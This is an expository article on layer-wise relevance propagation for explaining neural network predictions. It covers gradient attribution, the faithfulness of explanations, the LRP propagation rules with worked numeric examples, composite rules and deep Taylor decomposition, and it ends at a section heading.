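# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the explanation of deep neural networks: methods, tests and applications

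## What does it mean to explain a network's prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from the number the network produced and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until every input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, has a share of it. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) introduced LRP in 2015. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people.

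Such methods are needed because a network can be right for bad reasons. *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a 2025 retrospective from Fraunhofer HHI, describes a well-known case in which an image classifier recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them carried. Explanations of its individual predictions revealed this problem, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

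Much of the vocabulary below follows Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review published in the Proceedings of the IEEE in 2021. Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Christopher Anders and Klaus-Robert Müller wrote it at the two Berlin institutions where LRP began, and several of them had developed the method. They compare LRP with three other families of explanation methods, explain the theory, run tests on image classifiers, and describe applications in medicine and the sciences. They also admit to "a slightly biased point of view" that often draws on their own work, which is a reason for caution when LRP does best in their comparisons.

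### The network as a function

To explain a prediction, we treat the trained network as a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d), and returns one number f(x), the score. The inputs, called features, can be pixel values, a patient's clinical measurements or the ingredients of a building material. In classification, the score represents the evidence for one class. A network that distinguishes many classes computes a score for each and predicts the class with the highest score.

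Inside, the function is a chain of layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In the networks for which LRP's developers designed it, that function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In symbols:

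a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j · w_jk + b_k)

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, the number it outputs for the current input; w_jk is the weight between neuron j and neuron k; and b_k is the bias. With incoming activations 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3 and no bias, the total is −2, so neuron k outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of examples, and they then stay fixed. Anyone with access to the network can therefore look up every step of the calculation, but a person cannot see from millions of multiplications why this photograph received that score.

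A global explanation describes the model as a whole. For an image classifier, this might be a prototype, the input that gives the highest possible score for "boat". Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the simplest way of computing prototypes yields mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour, which often look unnatural. Even a realistic prototype does little to explain why the network only just classified a particular photograph as a boat. A local explanation shows which features of that photograph counted for or against the score. An attribution does this by giving each feature a number, called its relevance, and a heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the input. LRP is a local method, although Fraunhofer HHI describes a shift since 2018 towards the concepts and components inside a model,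 partly with tools built on LRP.

LRP is also post hoc, meaning that it analyses a model that has already been trained, typically the most accurate one available. The alternative is to design a model that people can follow directly, such as a small decision tree or a linear model. The boundary between the two approaches is not firm. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, criticise the field for having no consistent definition or test of what makes a model inherently explainable. Most techniques used in practice to explain large language models are post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

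### Attribution from a single gradient

Samek and colleagues introduce attribution with the example of a two-layer network that predicts the compressive strength of a concrete sample from its age and composition. For one sample, the network predicts low strength, and the attribution shows which features were responsible. Low cement content and below-average age both lower the prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag, a by-product of ironmaking, partly offsets their effect.

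The calculation behind this is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function near some point by a straight one. It needs a reference point x̃, an input close to x at which the score is zero (a "root point"). It also needs the gradient at that point, ∇f(x̃), which lists how fast the score changes when each feature alone changes slightly. Then:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i R_i, with R_i = [∇f(x̃)]_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

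The relevance R_i of feature i is the gradient of the score with respect to that feature, taken at the reference point, times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. The score at the reference point is zero, so it drops out. The approximation omits every term that involves curvature or an interaction between features. These terms are zero for a linear model, so the relevances add up exactly to the score.

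A feature receives relevance only if its value differs from the reference value and the score responds to it. Water gets none in a mix that contains exactly the reference amount, however much water matters to concrete in general. A feature that does not affect the score gets none either, however unusual its value. The product also determines the sign. If more cement raises the predicted strength, the gradient for cement is positive, but the second factor is negative for a mix with less cement than the reference, so cement receives negative relevance. An attribution always depends on what is taken as absent or normal, so the same sample could receive positive relevance for its cement if the reference were a cement-poor mix.

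Sensitivity analysis, an older technique that is easy to run, needs no reference point and ranks features by the size of the gradient at x. But for a network that detects cars, as Montavon and colleagues put it, this explains what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

### Why the formula fails in deep networks

The formula works tolerably for the small concrete model but runs into trouble in deep networks, first because it relies on a single reference point. The toy function f(x) = x + max(0, x − 5) shows the problem. Its first term acts everywhere, its second only on inputs above 5. At x = 8 the score is 8 + 3 = 11. The only root point is 0, where the gradient is 1, so the formula gives a relevance of 1 · (8 − 0) = 8, which is 3 less than the score. The straight line through the root point misses the effect that begins at 5. The same problem occurs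 many times in a deep network, because some neurons respond to only a few inputs while others respond to a wide range. The score therefore mixes local and global effects, and Samek and colleagues consider it difficult, perhaps impossible, to find one reference point from which a straight line accounts for both.

ReLU networks without biases avoid this problem. Montavon and colleagues observe that for these networks, a point very close to the all-zero input lies on the same linear piece of the function as x. The formula is then exact and reduces to the gradient times the input. But the explanation now depends entirely on one gradient, and gradients in deep networks are erratic.

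A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region but can jump at the border between two. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradients themselves change with depth. They built networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the correlation between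 the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves about a thousandth of it after ten layers.

These networks were untrained, however, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It is also much milder in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For a 100-layer network of this kind, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 without that scaling. So the halving per layer does not apply to every network in use. In one example with a trained network, Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier without skip connections. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score did. A heatmap made from that gradient would flicker from frame to frame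 while the network's answer stayed much the same.

The remaining problem is to find a reference point, which should lie close to x, have a score of zero and still look like real data. With images, the search easily ends at an adversarial example, an input that differs imperceptibly from the original but gets a completely different output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term. Suppose x is a photograph of a dog and x̃ is the same photograph with a faint pattern of pixel changes that brings the "dog" score down to zero. The differences x_i − x̃_i consist only of that pattern, so the formula spreads the relevance over it and the reader learns nothing about the dog.

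Such points are very close by. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that in convolutional networks (the classic design for images) with random weights, a single gradient step is very likely to flip the decision at a distance of roughly 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of inputs. Samek and colleagues give the input size of VGG-16 as 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, for which 1/√d is 1/224, or less than half a percent, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The proof covers only untrained networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, so it does not establish this distance for VGG-16. It does suggest that the large number of inputs is part of the cause. Samek and colleagues also argue, informally, that many tiny effects on individual pixels add up to a large effect on the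 score.

Later explanation methods are largely ways around these obstacles. Some average the gradient over many points, others cover parts of the input without using the gradient, and LRP splits up the score one layer at a time, because the function within a single layer is still simple.

### Faithfulness, understandability and plausibility

Different methods produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, and calling one better is ambiguous without saying whether it is more faithful, plausible or understandable. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes. Plausibility is how closely it matches what a person expects, and therefore how convincing it is. Understandability is how well the intended reader can grasp it and draw correct conclusions from it.

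The classifier with the watermark separates the first two:

- Faithfulness: a heatmap that marks the watermark is faithful, odd as it looks.
- Plausibility: a heatmap that neatly outlines the horse is plausible, and it misreports what this network does.
- Understandability: an attribution to "cement" and "age" makes sense to anyone, while one to "superplasticizer" makes sense only to people who know concrete, even if both are correct.

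Terminology in the literature varies. "Fidelity" often stands for faithfulness, "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and "readability" or "human-interpretability" for something close to understandability.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that the model never used. They suggest this may be the worst case, since an implausible explanation would at least have put the judge on guard. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), what matters is how well the user understands the model's reasoning, and an explanation can be convincing without helping with that.

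An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

A faithful explanation also doesn't establish anything about the world outside the model. If the attribution for the concrete sample is faithful, it shows that the network relied on cement and age, but not that concrete gains its strength in the way the network calculates it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that neither accurate predictions nor faithful explanations are enough to establish this.

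Complete faithfulness is not a realistic aim. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that a perfectly accurate and complete explanation would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise hold that every explanation is an approximation and that somebody will always find an input on which it fails, so researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. People cannot judge this by eye, because anyone who already knew how the network decides would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results can change from one model or task to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

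## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work?

LRP relies on the fact that a single neuron does little more than add up weighted inputs. It divides the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer according to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for neural networks and for "bag of words" classifiers, an older type that uses statistics of small image patches.

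They defined LRP by constraints and not by one formula. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the score:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i

Here k runs over the neurons of one layer, j over those of the layer below, and i over the inputs. In the stricter version that Bach and colleagues use, each neuron must also pass down exactly as much relevance as it receives. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it.

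Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. The linear score 3·x1 − x2 equals 5 at the point (2, 1). Dividing the 5 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms, 6 and 1, gives x1 about 4.29 and x2 about 0.71. These shares add up to the score, but x2 receives a positive share even though it lowered the score. Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy conservation, so LRP has a family of propagation rules.

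### From the score back to the inputs

An LRP explanation takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Choose the output to explain. Its relevance is its score, and all other outputs get zero.
3. Go back through the layers from top to bottom, and use a propagation rule to divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them.
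4. Draw the relevance of the inputs as a heatmap, usually with red for positive and blue for negative values.

Software often rescales the relevance values before drawing them, for example to the range from −1 to 1. The colours then show how relevance is distributed within an image, but not how high the score was.

The simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, copies the proportions of the forward pass. Let z_jk = a_j · w_jk be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, and let z_k be the sum of all contributions to k plus its bias. Then:

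R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

If neuron j supplied a third of neuron k's total input, neuron j gets a third of k's relevance. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer above, so it gets no relevance and passes none to the layer below.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), f = h1 + 2·h2

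For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and the score is 3 + 2·1 = 5. The backward pass starts by assigning h1 and h2 relevances of 3 and 2, their contributions to the score. x1 contributes 2 to h1 and x2 contributes 1, so the 3 units of relevance at h1 split into 2 and 1. x1 contributes 2 to h2 and x2 contributes −1, so the 2 units at h2 split into (2/1)·2 = 4 for x1 and (−1/1)·2 = −2 for x2. In total, x1 gets 2 + 4 = 6 and x2 gets 1 − 2 = −1, which add up to the score of 5.

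### Rules that reduce noise

At h2, the input x1 received twice the neuron's relevance, and x2 received a negative share that offset the excess. This effect can be much larger. If a neuron receives 100 from one input and −99 from another, its activation is 1, and LRP-0 passes 100 times the neuron's relevance to the first input and −99 times to the second. In a deep network, many such nearly cancelling amounts cover the heatmap with red and blue specks.

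Samek and colleagues show that using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives exactly the gradient times the input. In the small network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (6, −1) again. LRP-0 therefore does not reduce the problem of shattered gradients. The other rules depart from it to get a steadier result.

LRP-epsilon adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

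R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The sign term makes the constant move negative totals away from zero too. With ε = 1, the neuron with inputs 100 and −99 passes down 50 and −49.5 times its relevance, half as much as before. The rule shrinks everything a neuron passes down by the same factor, so signs and proportions at that neuron stay the same. Weakly active neurons, including those whose inputs nearly cancel, lose the largest share. In the small network, suppose we use ε = 1 between the hidden neurons and the inputs, with LRP-0 above. Then h1 passes down three quarters of its relevance, 1.5 to x1 and 0.75 to x2, while h2 passes down only half, 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. The result is (3.5, −0.25), which adds up to 3.25 instead of 5 because the constant absorbs the other 1.75.

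LRP-gamma, which comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues' overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), strengthens the positive weights instead. With w⁺ = max(0, w):

R_j = Σ_k [a_j · (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i · (w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺)] · R_k

The sum in the denominator includes the bias, which the rule modifies in the same way. With γ = 1, every positive weight doubles. For the neuron with inputs 100 and −99, the two factors shrink to about 1.98 and −0.98. In the small network, the split between h1 and h2 stays at 3 and 2 because both output weights are positive and so both double. The split at h1 is also unchanged. At h2, the contributions are now 4 and −1 with a total of 3, so x1 gets (4/3)·2 = 2.67 and x2 gets (−1/3)·2 = −0.67. Adding the relevance from h1 gives (4.67, 0.33).

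The alpha-beta rule separates positive from negative contributions and fixes how much weight each group gets:

R_j = Σ_k (α · z_jk⁺ / Σ_i z_ik⁺ + β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_i z_ik⁻) · R_k, with α + β = 1

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. At h2, x1 then gets all 2 units and x2 gets nothing, and the final result is (4, 1). The other common choice is α = 2 and β = −1, where the supporting inputs of a neuron share twice its relevance and the opposing inputs share minus one times it. This limits the amplification but keeps some evidence against the prediction. At neurons such as h1, which have no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0. If the software treats it as zero, h1 passes down 6 units instead of 3.

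Pixels need a rule of their own, because zero means "inactive" for a ReLU neuron but only "black" for a pixel (if the scale starts there). LRP-0 can never give a black pixel any relevance, since its contribution is zero whatever its weight. The rule for bounded inputs uses the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, l_i and h_i:

R_i = Σ_j [(x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_i′ (x_i′·w_i′j − l_i′·w_i′j⁺ − h_i′·w_i′j⁻)] · R_j

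For a positive weight, the numerator is (x_i − l_i)·w_ij, which measures how far the pixel lies above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is (x_i − h_i)·w_ij, which measures how far the pixel lies below its maximum, and neither numerator can be negative. If the inputs of the small network range from 0 to 3, the result is (3, 2). Half the relevance of h2 now goes to x2, because an x2 of 3 would have set h2 to zero.

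The flat rule is cruder and divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of weights and activations.

| Rule between hidden neurons and inputs | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bounded inputs, range 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

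The sign of x2's relevance depends on the rule and can also depend on the rule's parameter. Under LRP-gamma, the relevance of x2 is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), which is negative for γ below 0.5 and positive above it. As γ grows, the result approaches that of the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.

Either sign for the relevance of x2 can be defended. A small increase in x2 lowers the score, which agrees with the −1 from LRP-0. But x2 also supplies a third of h1, which contributes more to the score than h2 does, and the other rules give less weight to x2's inhibiting effect on h2. A blue patch in a heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it. The next section considers whether theory favours one of the rules.

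### Biases and missing relevance

All the sums in the small network were 5 (except with ε) because it has no biases. Suppose h1 has a bias of 1, which raises its activation to 4 and the score to 6. LRP-0 then divides the relevance of 4 at h1 into 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and 1 for the bias. The bias's share isn't passed to any input, so the inputs still get (6, −1), which adds up to 5, one less than the score. With a bias of −1, the score falls to 4, but the inputs still get (6, −1), which adds up to one more than the score.

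Trained networks usually have biases in many layers, so conservation rarely holds exactly. To fix this in linear models, Bach and colleagues mention dividing the bias equally among the inputs. In the example with the positive bias, each input would get an extra 0.5. This restores the sum, but it gives relevance to inputs that contributed nothing.

### Different rules for different layers

Early users of LRP chose one rule and applied it to the whole network. The practice later shifted to composites, which use different rules at different depths. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual pattern for image classifiers:

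- Near the output, where every neuron has connections to all neurons of the layer below, practitioners use LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon with a small ε.
- In the convolutional layers, whose neurons each see only a small patch of the layer below, they use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2. Samek and colleagues prefer LRP-gamma in the lower ones.
- At the pixels, they use the flat rule or the rule for bounded inputs.

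Composites use different rules in different layers because each rule has weaknesses when used alone. LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks. The alpha-beta rule produces clean heatmaps, but they barely change with the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. With the alpha-beta rule in all layers, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights much the same areas as the heatmap for "Bernese mountain dog", because the rule follows whichever features activate the network strongly. In a composite, the rule near the output preserves the negative contributions that distinguish the two classes, and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below limits noise, so the heatmaps separate the two animals.

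The more convolutional layers use the flat rule, the coarser the heatmap becomes, until only a rough outline of the relevant region is left. The rule makes no sense in fully connected layers, where it would give every neuron the same relevance.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of whom belong to the group that developed LRP, were the first to measure the benefit of composites, which others had judged only by eye. They computed how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. They tested CaffeNet on the roughly 10,000 images of Pascal VOC 2007 and VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet. By their count, CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21.

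The differences were clearest for objects that filled at most a quarter of the image. On Pascal VOC, the best composite placed 31 per cent of the positive relevance inside the bounding box, compared with 24 per cent for LRP-0 and 16 per cent for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1. Spreading the relevance evenly over the image would have placed 10 per cent there. On ImageNet, the best composite placed 40 per cent inside the box, LRP-0 24 per cent and the alpha-beta rule 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for an even spread. LRP-0 fell furthest behind in the deeper network, as one would expect from shattered gradients.

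Over ImageNet objects of all sizes, however, the advantage nearly disappears. The best composite reached 71.4 per cent, and Guided Backprop, a gradient method that keeps only positive signals during the backward pass, reached 71.0. A composite with α = 1 scored slightly lower than the alpha-beta rule alone at the same α (69.0 against 69.9 per cent). The measure also assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with the average colour, and the network's score fell more when they covered the object. This supports the assumption on average, but a heatmap that correctly exposed a shortcut in the background would still count as a failure.

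Composites also leave the user with many choices. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, followed the usual pattern but set ε to 1 in the fully connected layers, while Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe values far below 1 as normal. The effect of a given ε depends on the size of the totals in the layer, so a value that suits one network can remove most of the relevance in another.

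### LRP as a modified gradient pass

Modern neural network software computes gradients automatically, and LRP can reuse this feature. Samek and colleagues write the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j · c_j. An ordinary gradient computation passes the factors from layer to layer by the chain rule. LRP-gamma uses nearly the same equation, but strengthens the positive weights and corrects for the larger total. Setting γ = 0 makes the factor equal to the gradient.

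For a single layer, the calculation has four steps, shown here with the first layer of the small network and LRP-0:

1. Run the layer forward, with modified weights if the rule calls for them, to get the totals z = (3, 1).
2. Divide the relevance of the hidden neurons, (3, 2), by these totals to get s = (1, 2).
3. Multiply s backwards through the weights, which is what a gradient function does. This gives c = (1 + 2, 1 − 2) = (3, −1).
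4. Multiply c by the inputs (2, 1) to get the relevance (6, −1).

This is easy to program for a network whose layers form a simple chain, such as VGG-16. For networks with skip connections, such as the image classifier ResNet-50, Samek and colleagues change the forward pass instead. They replace each layer's output with z, the total from the modified weights, multiplied by the ratio of the true output to z, and they set the software to treat that ratio as a constant. At h2 with γ = 1, z is 3 and the true output is 1, so the ratio is 1/3 and the layer still outputs 1. But the software now computes the gradient from the modified weights, (2, −1), divided by 3. One ordinary gradient call then produces the LRP explanation, using about three times as much computation as a single forward pass.

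Several packages already implement LRP. The LRP Toolbox of 2016 supported Caffe, Matlab and Python, and iNNvestigate brought LRP to Keras in 2019. As researchers moved to PyTorch, Captum became a general collection of explanation methods for it. Zennit is a PyTorch library built specifically for LRP, with ready-made rules and composites. For whole datasets, its companion tool CoRelAy groups large numbers of heatmaps by similarity, and another, ViRelAy, displays the groups in a browser.

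### Which output to explain

The choice of output in the second step of the algorithm can change an explanation as much as the choice of rule. LRP can produce a separate heatmap for each class, including classes that the network did not predict. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses LRP this way to find the words that count as evidence for or against each possible topic of a text. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Users of LRP normally remove the softmax and start from the raw score, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* does for a network that recognises people by their walk.

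The raw score for one class does not show whether the network found more evidence for another class. Samek and colleagues give the example of an image with a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explain the score for "passenger car", both vehicles receive positive relevance because the locomotive also has features that raise this score.

They then explain the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the image shows a passenger car divided by the probability that it shows anything else. The locomotive now turns blue because its features raise the score for "locomotive" more than the score for "passenger car", which makes "passenger car" less probable. Suppose a region adds 3 to the car's score and 5 to the locomotive's. If the locomotive is the only other likely class, the region contributes +3 to the car's score but about −2 to its log-odds.

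LRP's propagation rules need layers of neurons, so Samek and colleagues rewrite the log-odds as two extra layers on top of the network. The first computes the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of every other class, (w_c − w_k) · a, where a stands for the activations of the last hidden layer and w_c and w_k for the weights of the two classes. The second takes a "soft minimum" of these gaps, a smooth function dominated by the smallest gap, which is the gap to the highest-scoring alternative. The heatmaps for the class score and the log-odds are compatible, since the first explains why the network found evidence for a passenger car and the second explains why it preferred that class to the alternatives.

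If the score being explained is negative, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 keeps the minus sign through every layer to the input, so features that supported the class appear as evidence against it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn of this because a raw score can be negative.

### Relative LRP

The number of rules and parameters has led some researchers to look for a replacement. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose a rule with no parameters and, outside skip connections, no division by a neuron's total. In a fully connected layer it is:

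R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / M_k) · R_k

where M_k is the number of inputs to neuron k. They see division by totals close to zero as the main weakness of LRP. This diagnosis depends on how one writes LRP-0. Their version leaves the bias out of the denominator, which can then be tiny although the neuron is strongly active. If the denominator includes the bias, as it does for Samek and colleagues, it equals the activation of any active ReLU neuron and cancels against the activation in R_k. The noise that remains comes from the gradient.

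In the small network, the new rule gives (12.5, 1.25), or about (4.55, 0.45) when rescaled to sum to 5. The rule gives more weight than LRP-0 to paths through strongly active neurons, here h1. Nyiri and Gibaru say that their rule satisfies conservation up to a factor. This is a weak property, because any set of numbers can be rescaled to a given total unless they sum to zero.

The evidence for Relative LRP comes from its developers' own experiments. In one, they trained a classifier based on VGG-16 to tell cats from dogs, kept only the 15 per cent of input values that a method rated most relevant, and set the rest to zero. The classifier was right on 81 per cent of the images with Relative LRP and 62 per cent with the best of the older rules. Guessing would be right about half the time. Relative LRP also performed best in tests with VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on about 2,000 images from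 a synthetic version of ImageNet.

But all the competitors were single rules applied to the entire network, although composites had been standard practice for years. One was the alpha-beta rule with α = β = 0.5, an odd choice because a positive β gives inhibiting inputs positive relevance. On ResNet-50, LRP-epsilon overflowed numerically and LRP-gamma gave very poor images, so Nyiri and Gibaru compared their rule only with alpha-beta. Samek and colleagues had already explained ResNet-50 successfully with a composite. The results are reasonable evidence that Relative LRP is better than any older rule used alone, but they don't show whether it improves on LRP as practitioners use it.

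## What justifies the propagation rules?

Different propagation rules can assign relevances of opposite sign to the same input, so a user needs a reason to prefer one rule. Requiring conservation doesn't provide one, even if negative relevance is also ruled out. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) call a heatmap that meets both conditions "consistent", and point out that a heatmap assigning the whole score to the first pixel would be consistent.

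The original choice of LRP rules has been described as "mainly heuristic", and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) was proposed as a theory from which to derive rules. DTD applies the Taylor formula to one neuron at a time instead of to the whole network, because finding a reference point for a single neuron takes only simple geometry.

### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Suppose the backward pass has reached neuron k and given it relevance R_k. DTD passes this relevance down as follows:

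1. Treat R_k as a function of the activations a in the layer below.
2. Replace this function, which depends on everything above neuron k, with a simpler one called a relevance model: the activation of k times a constant, a_k · c_k.
3. Choose a root point ã, a set of lower-layer activations at which the model is zero.
4. Expand the model around ã. Neuron j receives the first-order term c_k · w_jk · (a_j − ã_j).
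5. Add up what neuron j receives from all the neurons it feeds. This is R_j, and the procedure starts again one layer down.

While neuron k is active, the relevance model is linear, so the expansion in step 4 adds no error and any error comes from step 2.

A neuron has infinitely many root points, and each way of choosing one produces a different rule. Samek and colleagues obtain LRP-gamma by starting at the actual activations and lowering each in proportion to its size, with an extra factor of 1 + γ for those with positive weights:

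ã_j = a_j − t · a_j · (1 + γ) if w_jk ≥ 0, and ã_j = a_j − t · a_j otherwise

Neuron j then receives t · c_k · a_j · (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺). These amounts must add up to R_k, which determines the step size t and produces the denominator of LRP-gamma. With γ = 0, all activations shrink at the same rate. In a network without biases they reach zero together, and the result is LRP-0.

The neuron h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) from the two-input example shows the effect. At the input (2, 1), it has activation 1 and relevance 2, so c is 2. The neuron's root points are all the points where x1 equals x2.

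| Rule | Root point | Distance from (2, 1) | Relevance to x1 | Relevance to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 4 | −2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bounded inputs, range 0 to 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The signs differ because the rules compare the input with different reference values. LRP-0 compares x2 = 1 with 0, and increasing x2 inhibits h2. The rule for bounded inputs compares x2 with 1.5, and lowering x2 from 1.5 to 1 increases h2. The alpha-beta rule uses x2's actual value as the reference, so x2 receives no relevance.

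Montavon and colleagues choose root points according to the values that a layer's inputs can take. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the root point shouldn't be either, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 guarantees this. Pixels have a lowest and a highest value, which leads to the rule for bounded inputs. If inputs can take any value, they use the nearest root point, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. They proved that these rules give consistent heatmaps for a network with one hidden layer, no positive biases and an output that sums the hidden activations. They also trained such a network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. The relevances from DTD added up to the score, while a single Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby point lost a large part of it.

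### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The proof for a ReLU network without biases writes each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k · c_k, and shows that this factor is the gradient:

1. The relevance of the output is the score itself, so its factor is 1. The derivative of the score with respect to itself is also 1.
2. The total input of an active neuron k equals its activation a_k. LRP-0 therefore gives neuron j the sum of (a_j · w_jk / a_k) · a_k · c_k over all active neurons k. The a_k cancels, which leaves c_j = Σ_k w_jk · c_k.
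3. A small increase in a_j raises each active neuron k by w_jk times as much and leaves the inactive ones at zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a_j is the sum of w_jk times the derivative with respect to a_k, again over the active neurons.
4. The factors and the derivatives start at the same value and follow the same equation downwards, so they are equal in every layer. At the inputs, R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

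The layer-by-layer procedure has no benefit over the gradient if every layer uses LRP-0, so any advantage must come from the other rules. LRP-0 is also noisy, and Samek, Arras and colleagues object in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that its implied reference point, which is close to the all-zero input, is usually far from the actual input and causes spurious negative relevance.

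LRP-gamma differs from the gradient in how it treats neurons that are barely active. In the chain rule, a neuron is either on or off, so its influence on the gradient jumps when it crosses zero. LRP-gamma instead multiplies by the neuron's activation divided by its total input under the modified weights. For a neuron that receives inputs of 100 and −99, with γ = 1, this ratio is 1/101, and it falls to zero as the neuron switches off. Samek and colleagues call this a smooth variant of the chain rule and compare it to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This smoothness makes the heatmaps steadier, but not necessarily more faithful.

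### Problems with the root points

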